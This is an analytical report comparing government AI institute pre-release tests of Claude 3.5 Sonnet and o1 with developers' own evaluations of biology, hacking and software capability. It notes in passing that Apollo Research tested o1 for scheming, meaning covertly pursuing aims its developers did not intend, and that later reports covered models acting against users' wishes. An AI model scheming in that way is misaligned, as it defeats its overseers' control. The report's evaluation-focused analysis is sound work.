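# Overlap between government pre-deployment tests and AI developers' own dangerous capability evaluations

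## Who tests a model before release, and why the same domains recur

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as aid work on a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one. Since 2024, an American and a British government institute have also often tested the same models before release, mostly on the same subjects. A developer evaluation is a test that the developer runs or has an outside group run for it. A government pre-deployment test is run by a state body that gets access to the model before the public does.

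The best-documented cases of governments and developers testing the same model date from late 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), as they were then called, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published a technical report on each. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts of the same models. Both models are far behind those on sale in 2026, so their scores don't show how dangerous current models are. The cases are still useful because outsiders can see some of both the government and developer tests.

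### How a test works

The simplest tests are sets of questions. The model answers them, another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct answers checks the grading. A model by itself only produces text, so to test practical skills, testers build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and act in many steps.

US AISI and UK AISI describe their scaffold in the report on Sonnet. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model reasons in writing and proposes an action. The scaffold turns the proposal into a command, runs it in a sealed-off virtual environment and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the institutes added Ghidra, a program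 for reverse-engineering compiled software.

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks. Someone builds a system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, inside it. Anyone who exploits the weakness can read the flag. Scoring takes no judgement, since the submitted string is either right or wrong. When the US institute tested o1, an attempt failed once the model had produced 100 messages without submitting the flag.

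How well a model does depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting it to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the upgraded Sonnet completed 14.9% of tasks on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer chores that the model carries out by looking at screenshots, when it had 15 steps for each. After Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps, the same model completed 22%. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Developers can fail at this too. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was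 low.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, if a model tries each of three tasks three times and solves two of them at least once, its pass@3 is two-thirds.

- Task A: failure, failure, success
- Task B: failure, failure, failure
- Task C: success, success, failure

The model solved A and C at least once, so pass@3 is two out of three, or 67%. The average for a single attempt, pass@1, is three successes in nine, or 33%. The gap can be much wider on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a task that a model solves one time in ten has about a 65% chance of being solved within ten attempts. The institutes use pass@k where a user can easily check whether an attempt has worked, because such a user can keep trying, and a hacker,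 for example, may need only one success. For a customer-service test, where a shop needs reliability, Anthropic's addendum also reports the share of tasks that the model gets right every time. That figure would be zero for the three tasks above.

Testers also run the same tasks on models that are already available, to see how much the new model adds to what people can already do. For the upgraded Sonnet, the institutes used the earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. These comparisons are rough. In the first test, the institutes had tuned their scaffold mainly to the two versions of Sonnet, which could have inflated Sonnet's results relative to the OpenAI models'. They accepted this because it made them less likely to miss a real jump in ability. Unlike the institutes, Anthropic left the o1 family out of its own benchmark tables,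 saying that those models use much more computation before answering.

### What the developers had committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that ties release to test results. A revised version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before the upgraded Sonnet came out. Anthropic commits in the policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk at an acceptable level. These measures are grouped into graded sets called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, and every Anthropic model at the time operated under ASL-2.

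Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* names two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One is the ability to carry out complex AI research independently, and the other is the ability to give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also tested for hacking ability, though it was not one of the two thresholds.

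Before releasing Sonnet, Anthropic tested its CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. It found the model stronger than before in all three areas, but judged that none of the results called for ASL-3 safeguards. The company says Sonnet had not triggered the policy's full evaluation protocol, so it tested more than its rules required. Outsiders can do little with the findings on catastrophic risk, because the addendum covers them in one paragraph without numbers, although it includes pages of scores for coding, mathematics and vision.

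According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated each model's risk in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The model's overall rating was the highest of the four. If a model passed the threshold for high risk, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium. For GPT-4o, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other categories, so the overall rating was medium. OpenAI released o1 after rating it medium for biological and chemical harm and for persuasion (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, 2025).

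Both policies have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular Risk Reports on its models. OpenAI's 2025 revision calls for systematic tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or AI self-improvement. It calls for research, but not systematic tests, on nuclear and radiological weapons, and no longer lists persuasion.

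### The two institutes

The UK institute grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US institute was founded the same year within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on developing tests together, following commitments made at the summit. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that the institutes planned at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly available model. By that autumn they were testing unreleased models.

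Agreements with the companies made this possible. The wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* dates the US institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists British agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which have shared models for evaluation before deployment. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the American programme added Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

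Access under these agreements is voluntary, and the US institute has no regulatory authority to demand a model. This was true under President Biden and has not changed under the next administration.

Both bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its abbreviation. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and changed its name again in autumn 2026. On 29 September, the president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the US body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is now its official name and the heading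 of its NIST page. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, also uses the new name and reports that the center had stopped publishing its research.

The US institute's remit changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute now also assesses models from rival countries and is supposed to protect American technology from foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

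### The joint tests of 2024

In a joint test, the two institutes coordinate but run their own tests, then publish the results together. The first covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four domains: biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the efficacy of safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes reported on only the first three domains on 18 December. Both times, they gave the developer their initial findings before release.

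According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, other US government agencies lent experts for the tests: the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for cyber, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology. The cyber experts read transcripts of the model at work and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the tasks were, and on what the model's strengths and limits might mean for real operations. A developer could hire people with similar training, but it would struggle to find anyone with the NSA's current knowledge of what attackers do.

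In both tests, staff first ran trial versions of the tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and environments and then ran the full set. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adapted their scaffold to help it recover from errors and ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

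In both reports, the institutes caution readers against taking the results as a sign of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They call their findings preliminary and describe them as a partial assessment, at one point in time, of a version that may differ from the one on sale. They also write that judging how large or likely a risk is requires considering a range of other factors, which they did not examine. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, ended in such a judgement. Its addendum mentions the joint test but gives none of the institutes' results, so the published record does not show whether those results affected the decision to release.

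### Which domains overlapped

The table shows who tested what before release. OpenAI tested o1 in the four categories of its framework. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested o1 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that a model's developers did not intend. Anthropic also brought in METR, a non-profit that studies how well models work on their own, to assess Sonnet independently.

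| Domain | Sonnet: Anthropic | Sonnet: the institutes | o1: OpenAI | o1: the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes, within CBRN | Both; UK findings unpublished | Yes, within CBRN | Both; UK findings unpublished |
| Cyber | Yes | Both | Yes | Both |
| Software and AI development | Yes, as a sign of autonomy | Both | Yes, as model autonomy | Both |
| Safeguards | Yes | Both | Yes | None published |
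| Nuclear | Yes, within CBRN | None published | Yes, within CBRN | None published |
| Persuasion | None published | None published | Yes | None published |
| Scheming | None published | None published | Yes, by Apollo Research | None published |

For both models, the government institutes and the developer tested biology, cyber and software capabilities. Their safeguard tests overlapped only for Sonnet. The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, which would have made a test of its safeguards hard to interpret. Only the developers' tests covered nuclear weapons, persuasion and scheming. The institutes published no tests in a domain that the developer had not also covered, so anything the government tests of these two models added must come from how they were done and who did them.

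The domains coincide partly because developers and governments both began by looking for very large-scale harms that a general-purpose model might enable more people to cause. OpenAI has since defined "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few misuses of a chatbot could do that much harm, and weapons and large-scale hacking are the obvious candidates.

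Software development is on the list for less direct reasons. Anthropic and the institutes used much the same kind of test but justified it differently. Anthropic used software engineering tasks as an early indicator that a model could act autonomously. The institutes argued that a model good at engineering could help make other software, including AI, more capable.

Politics also contributed to the overlap. The summit at Bletchley Park produced commitments on testing before either institute had much of a programme, and the memorandum of 2024 built on them. Governments also had their own priorities, and cyber defence and biosecurity already had agencies with staff to lend, as the o1 test showed. Persuasion and scheming have no comparable agency, which may help explain why neither institute published a test of either. The missing nuclear row is probably better explained by secrecy, since much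 of the knowledge needed to write good questions about nuclear weapons is classified and the US institute describes its own evaluations as unclassified.

The institutes have kept their focus on the same domains since they were renamed. Cyber and biosecurity still top the US institute's list of risks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included hacking and software engineering among its headline findings. The two institutes also still work together. In 2026, UK AISI published a joint cyber assessment with its US counterpart of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

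The same domains also recur partly because tests for them were already available. Good tests are slow and expensive to write, and in 2024 a handful of public ones covered these subjects. The US institute used public question sets and tasks in all three recurring domains, while its British counterpart relied more on privately written tasks. Developers could use the public tests too, so in some cases governments and developers may have used the same questions.

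## Biology: the same questions asked in different ways

The clearest overlap between developer and government tests is a set of 108 questions called ProtocolQA. Each question gives a protocol, the written procedure for a laboratory experiment, that contains a deliberate serious error. It describes the bad result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI and the US institute both tested o1 on these questions in late 2024, but they used different formats and compared the model with different groups of scientists.

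ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse's public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. US AISI kept the multiple-choice format and used the scores FutureHouse had collected from PhD-level biologists. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI write that the model appeared to do worse than those biologists on ProtocolQA.

For its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) removed the answer options and had the model write a short answer. The published human scores no longer applied, so the company tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the group's consensus scored 57%. o1 scored 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, but every model scored lower than both the median scientist and the consensus.

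Both testers therefore found o1 worse than trained biologists at repairing a faulty protocol, but an earlier OpenAI result weakens that agreement. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it still used the multiple-choice format, and the final o1-preview model scored 81%, compared with about 79% for FutureHouse's biologists. On the open-ended questions, o1 and o1-preview did about equally well, so one would expect o1 to match the experts on multiple choice too, but the US institute placed it below them.

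One possible reason is that the institute had an early version of o1 with faulty output formatting. The institute may also have raised the human baseline when it adjusted the biologists' scores. FutureHouse had let the biologists skip questions, while the institute made the models answer every one, so the institute credited the biologists with what random guessing would have earned on the questions they skipped. For example, if a biologist skipped 20 of 100 four-option questions and got 70 of the others right, guessing would add 5 correct answers on average, raising the score from 70% to 75%.

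The change of format probably matters more. A model that can rule out two of four multiple-choice answers has an even chance of being right without knowing the fix, but problems in a laboratory don't come with a list of answers. Human scores fell from about 79% with the options to a median of 42% without them, which suggests how much the options help, although different people took the two versions. Open answers are also harder to grade, because someone has to decide whether a proposed fix is good enough. OpenAI's card doesn't explain how the company graded them.

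### What changed when the US institute varied its test

The US institute ran five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets on both Sonnet and o1. The table shows how each model compared with the human experts. The models had software tools for the first two sets.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
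| CloningScenarios | Multi-step DNA assembly | 33 | Much weaker | Weaker on single answers, level by majority vote |
| ProtocolQA | Faulty protocols | 108 | Much weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | Figures in papers | 181 | Much weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | Tables in papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The biologists who set the baseline for SeqQA and CloningScenarios could use outside software, so the institute gave the models a Python interpreter with packages for handling sequences, and also ran both sets without it. In the o1 test, the tools helped every model on SeqQA but made little difference on CloningScenarios. Sonnet was slightly ahead of the experts on SeqQA with the tools but well below them without, so a tester who left the tools out, as many earlier testers had, would have reached a different conclusion.

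For CloningScenarios, the institute also asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. This can help a lot when a model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. A model that picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time is wrong on most single attempts, but over 20 attempts the right answer will usually get the most votes. Unlike pass@k, this method doesn't require the user to recognise a correct answer. o1 matched the experts this way, but with only 33 questions, each one is worth 3 percentage points, and the standard error at a score near 60% is about 9 points. The institute didn't try the method on SeqQA because its 600 questions would have needed 12,000 answers, compared with 660 for CloningScenarios.

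The institute also tested how much the answer options help. It removed the options from 200 SeqQA questions, 40 from each of five sub-categories. It chose sub-categories whose questions have a single unambiguous answer, usually a number, so that grading needed no judgement. Most models, including o1, scored lower without the options, except on a task that involved counting the pieces into which an enzyme would cut a DNA sequence. On that task, o1 and several others did about as well in either format.

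Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379. If 379 is among the options, a model that works out 380 can pick it and get full marks. Whether 380 should count as correct depends on the use, since an error of one in 380 would seldom matter in lab work. OpenAI made the same kind of change to ProtocolQA that the institute made to SeqQA, so neither conversion is a check on the other.

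In another run, without tools, the institute let models decline to answer. The models declined more often than the human experts and were still less accurate on the questions they answered. This limits how useful they are to a novice, who can't easily tell a confident mistake from good advice.

### Tests that only OpenAI ran

US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge in their report on Sonnet that the American biology tests covered practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. OpenAI tested both. It did much of the weapons-related testing on a pre-mitigation model, which lacked the released version's safety training. The released version consistently refused some of the questions.

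o1 did better against experts on some of OpenAI's question sets than on others. On BioLP-Bench, another published test that uses faulty protocols, it scored 33–34%, while experts averaged 38.4%. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down, o1 beat the median expert's score of 57% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. It scored 59% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. That was 18 percentage points above GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave no human score.

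Two models can also compare differently on tests of much the same skill. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA, and GPT-4o scored 53%. On BioLP-Bench, Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-4o scored 17%. A harder test would lower both scores, but it's not obvious why GPT-4o, which led by only five points on ProtocolQA, should score more than twice as high as Sonnet on BioLP-Bench.

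OpenAI also showed 46 biology experts pairs of answers to long questions about biological threats, one from a model and one from a human expert who had used the internet. The human answer was always one of the three best OpenAI had collected. The judges preferred the pre-mitigation o1 for accuracy in 75% of comparisons, for clarity in 69% and for ease of execution in 80%. These results are much stronger than o1's ProtocolQA score would suggest. But the judges only read the procedures, and a fluent answer can look more workable than it is.

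In a smaller study, six biologists worked on such questions for a week with access to o1. All six said it sped up their searches, and two found it significantly helpful for information they wouldn't have found online. It also sometimes made things up. The study had no comparison group working without o1, so it records what the experts thought of the model but can't show how much better their answers were.

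The exercise closest to OpenAI's concern tested whether the pre-mitigation model could help design a novel chemical or biological threat. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, devised 34 scenarios and rated 22 medium risk and 12 low, with none high or critical. The model was good at pulling together published literature, but the experts found no significant help with designing something both new and feasible. Outsiders can't check that judgement without the transcripts, whereas anyone can rerun the government's LAB-Bench questions, which are public and harmless but less informative about weapons.

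### Whether o1 could help a novice

OpenAI rated o1 medium risk for chemical and biological threats. It concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but couldn't enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. If o1 had enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat, it would have passed the high-risk threshold that blocked release.

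OpenAI had drawn the same conclusion about o1-preview, and an outside critic objected that the tests didn't support it. A test can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA may well be easier, but o1-preview did as well as the experts on it. An almost finished version scored 69% on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI published no expert score for comparison. The only clear failure was on CloningScenarios, with 39% compared with about 60% for experts. Those questions may be harder than anything an attacker would need to solve, and o1-preview had to answer them in one go without the software that the experts used.

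The biology section of OpenAI's o1 card doesn't mention this criticism, but OpenAI had changed the tests in ways that partly address it. ProtocolQA was now open-ended and had a new human baseline, the tacit-knowledge questions had expert scores, and BioLP-Bench had replaced CloningScenarios. o1 still didn't clearly fail the new tests. It came within about five points of the experts on BioLP-Bench and beat the median expert on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's conclusion therefore rested mostly on a general belief about laboratory work, which none of its published tests had measured.

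The US institute, which had weaker evidence about weapons, drew a weaker conclusion. It remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk and recommended human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a practical task with a model than without one. The critic was asking for the same thing, and OpenAI was already developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

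### What outsiders could see

Unlike OpenAI, which published biology scores that a critic could dispute, Anthropic published none for Sonnet. Its addendum lists automated tests of CBRN knowledge, an assessment of whether the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks, and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help. It reports only that Sonnet improved in both knowledge and skills.

The public numbers therefore came from the US institute. They measure research skills rather than help with weapons, so they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's finding that the model didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. But outsiders learned from them that Sonnet, with the right software, could do slightly better than PhD-level biologists at handling DNA and protein sequences. The addendum had left this out.

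The joint report on each model says only that the UK institute is not publishing its biology results "at this time", and gives no reason. Secrecy is easy to defend here, since a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology could help someone cause harm. But without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the British tests repeated OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, contradicted it or covered something new.

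### Results from 2025 and 2026

UK AISI published some of its results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 AI systems but doesn't name the models behind its biology scores. The institute wrote a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which human experts scored 38%. A model first outscored the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models' scores were about 1.6 times the experts', which works out to roughly 61%. On the troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44%, and a model first outscored them in mid-2024. By late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested had outscored them, and the best scored a little over 80%.

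Models have outperformed experts on the British test since mid-2024, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. In December 2024, all the OpenAI models in the comparison scored below the median scientist's 42% on open-ended ProtocolQA. In 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, still below the stronger expert baseline of 54% that the company was using by then. Yet the British test and ProtocolQA both ask open-ended questions about experiments that go wrong, and the typical expert found them about equally hard.

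The planted errors in ProtocolQA may be harder for models than the everyday problems in the British questions. Lenient grading may also have inflated UK AISI's scores, since it uses language models to grade the answers and is still working on how to validate this grading. Outsiders can't settle this while the British questions are private and developers report so little about their own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 review, compares developers' reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests. It found that OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA for o3, a successor to o1, at least partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria.

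The uplift studies that the US institute asked for in 2024 have since appeared, and their results depend heavily on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory. UK AISI had non-experts write protocols for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate itself would rise by a smaller factor. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have, and a 40% success rate would have become about 76%.

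Other computer-based studies have found similar results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on several biology benchmarks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. They also did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that their involvement reduced the models' performance. Anthropic has run trials with specialists. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planning a dangerous scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

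The effect has been much smaller in laboratory work. The largest trial recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble work with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with only the internet, too few to show a difference either way. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps, with an 81–96% probability of a real benefit there, according to a statistical model.

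By the time of the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. A model could therefore do better than nearly all the experts on written questions and still make little difference to a beginner's lab work.

Two smaller pieces of evidence are harder to use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is a pilot study from Los Alamos, where staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker. It had only ten participants and found no significant effect. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no results for people working without a model, and the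 more determined participants may have used the model more.

OpenAI's claim about novices has therefore held up better than the tests it cited as evidence. If models of mid-2025 gave beginners only modest help in a laboratory, o1 probably gave them little. The trial's results can't be assumed to hold for later models, and developers no longer offer the same reassurance. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as high capability for biological and chemical risk, and it gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating in September. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

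For these newer models, there is no British biology result to compare with the developer's. UK AISI's 2026 reports on named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, deal with hacking or with models acting against their users' wishes. The US institute, which supplied the public biology scores in 2024, worked with UK AISI on the 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, but that also dealt with hacking. Private evaluators have partly filled the gap. SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions for o1, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the non-profit kept control of its methods.

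Even unpublished British tests can no longer be taken for granted. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic let the UK institute test Mythos 5 but in September 2026 withheld its successor, Mythos 5.1, from the institute's pre-release testing.

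## Hacking ability: three sets of tasks, three rankings

OpenAI and the two government institutes all tested o1's hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks before its release, and they got three different rankings. In OpenAI's tests, o1 did no better than its predecessor, o1-preview. In the US institute's tests, it beat every other model in the comparison. In the UK institute's, it was level with or behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published no hacking scores for Sonnet, so outsiders can compare the developer's results with the governments' for o1 but not for Sonnet.

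| | OpenAI | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Over 100 | 40 | 47 |
| Source | High-school, college and professional hacking competitions | Cybench, drawn from four professional-level competitions | 32 written for the institute, 15 from the CSAW competition |
| Private tasks | Not stated | None | 32 (68%) |
| Attempts at each task | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on each attempt | 60 rounds of tool use | 100 messages, with one tool call each | Not stated |
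| Tools | Kali Linux security tools | Kali Linux security tools, command line, Python, file editor, Ghidra | Same as the US institute |
| Difficulty scale | Level of the competition | Time the first human team took | Expert ratings from 0 to 6 |

Kali Linux is a version of Linux that comes with security-testing software. For the college and professional levels, OpenAI kept only tasks that took two or more steps to exploit and that nobody could solve by pasting in a textbook example. It waived this rule for the high-school tasks, which it doesn't use to judge risk.

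Stanford researchers assembled Cybench, which lists how long the first human team took to solve each task in competition. The times range from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. They are only a rough guide to difficulty because team sizes varied between competitions.

The UK institute had specialists rate its tasks by the skill someone would need to solve them. Level 1 is a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice (level 2) has one to three years of professional security experience, a practitioner (level 3) has three to ten, and an expert (level 4) is a veteran. Levels 5 and 6 are hackers working for moderately resourced and well-resourced states, respectively. Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, only two were at level 4, and none were higher.

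### What each tester found

With 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 46% of OpenAI's high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI concluded that o1 didn't improve real-world hacking ability enough to count as medium risk, and rated it low risk.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts, a pass@10 of 45%. Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14, or 35%. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, another on three attempts, and the third only once. o1's lead over Sonnet was smaller on single attempts, where their average success rates were about 35% and 30%.

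In the UK institute's tests, o1 solved 79% of the non-expert tasks within ten attempts, and Sonnet solved 90%. Much of the suite involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and in that category o1 solved no task that all the other models had failed. Sonnet solved one practitioner-level task that o1 didn't. The institute considered most of these differences within the margin of error.

US AISI and UK AISI published two different figures for o1's score on the apprentice tasks, neither of them higher than Sonnet's. Their summary gives 46% for both models. The detailed results, which refer to 13 tasks, give 46% for Sonnet but 36% for o1. Six tasks out of 13 is 46% and five is 38%, so no whole number of tasks gives 36%. The same report lists 36% as o1's score on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong place. But at least one other percentage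 in UK AISI's results doesn't fit its number of tasks either, so neither figure for o1 is safe to rely on.

### Why the rankings differ

OpenAI tested a nearly final version of o1 with its safety training in place, while the institutes had an early version. Safety training could lower a hacking score if it led the model to refuse some tasks, although OpenAI doesn't report that this happened.

o1 also had trouble using tools. OpenAI attributes most of the gap between o1 and o1-preview to o1-preview's better instruction-following. The institutes had adapted their scaffold to o1's problems, whereas OpenAI's account of its hacking tests mentions no such repair. This may explain why o1 looked better against o1-preview on Cybench than in OpenAI's tests. It doesn't explain the British ranking, since the UK institute had adapted its scaffold too.

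The limit on each attempt may also have affected the results. On Cybench, o1 kept solving more tasks as the number of messages grew, after the other models had largely levelled off. In the earlier test of Sonnet, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%. OpenAI's limit of 60 rounds could therefore have stopped o1 from solving some tasks while making little difference to o1-preview.

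The mix of tasks probably explains more of the difference. Fifteen of Cybench's 40 tasks are cryptography puzzles, including all three that only o1 solved. Without those three, o1 would have led Sonnet and o1-preview by only one task. Cryptography puzzles are often mainly mathematical, which favors a model trained to reason at length. The British suite also tested work on networks and inside operating systems. Its prompts usually told the model little more than where the flag was, so the model had to learn the rest by using tools, which was o1's weak point.

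The institutes had developed their scaffold mainly on Sonnet, which may have left that model with some advantage in the second test. With so few tasks, luck could also account for some of the differences.

### An accidental retest

The institutes tested Sonnet twice, first as the main subject and then, a month later, for comparison with o1. The two tests show how much a score can change when the model stays much the same, though the institutes hadn't planned them as a check on their own methods.

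On Cybench, Sonnet's pass@10 rose from 32.5% to 35%, or from 13 tasks to 14. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. On one task it went from four successes in ten attempts to seven, and on another from seven to ten.

On the British apprentice tasks, Sonnet's score rose from 36% (five tasks out of 14) to 46% (six out of 13). If the list had stayed at 14 tasks, the second score would have been 43%. The institutes don't explain why the list shrank. On the non-expert tasks, Sonnet scored 90% both times.

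The first test used a pre-release version of the upgraded Sonnet, which might have differed slightly from the released one. The June 2024 version of Sonnet had been public for months before either test, so it doesn't have this problem. US AISI and UK AISI named four British tasks that the June version failed on all ten attempts in the first test. It solved at least three of them in the second. Some of the difference is chance, since a task that a model solves only one time in ten can easily go unsolved in ten attempts. The changes to the scaffold may account for the rest.

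The British ranking looks especially unreliable after the retest. Sonnet's score on the apprentice tasks changed by ten percentage points, as much as the gap between the two published figures for o1. On Cybench its score changed by only 2.5 points, a quarter of o1's lead, so the American ranking has somewhat better support, though from a single repeat.

### What all three tests support

None of the three suites settles whether o1 was a better hacker than Sonnet, but all three support two conclusions that matter more for a release decision. First, o1 wasn't a large advance on the models already available. Even in its best result, it solved only four more of the 40 tasks than the next-best models.

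Second, o1's success rate fell sharply as tasks got harder. In OpenAI's tests, it fell from 46% at high-school level to 13% at college level. On Cybench, no model, including o1, solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. On the British suite, o1's score fell from 79% on non-expert tasks to less than half on apprentice tasks, and it failed every task that required apprentice-level skill in planning and carrying out an attack.

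OpenAI's low rating was therefore reasonable on this evidence, but o1 may have failed partly because it handled tools badly. If so, a better scaffold or further training could raise its score without adding to its knowledge of security. OpenAI called its results a lower bound, and the UK institute said it didn't have time to assess the ceiling of o1's abilities.

### Private tasks, expert readers and human hints

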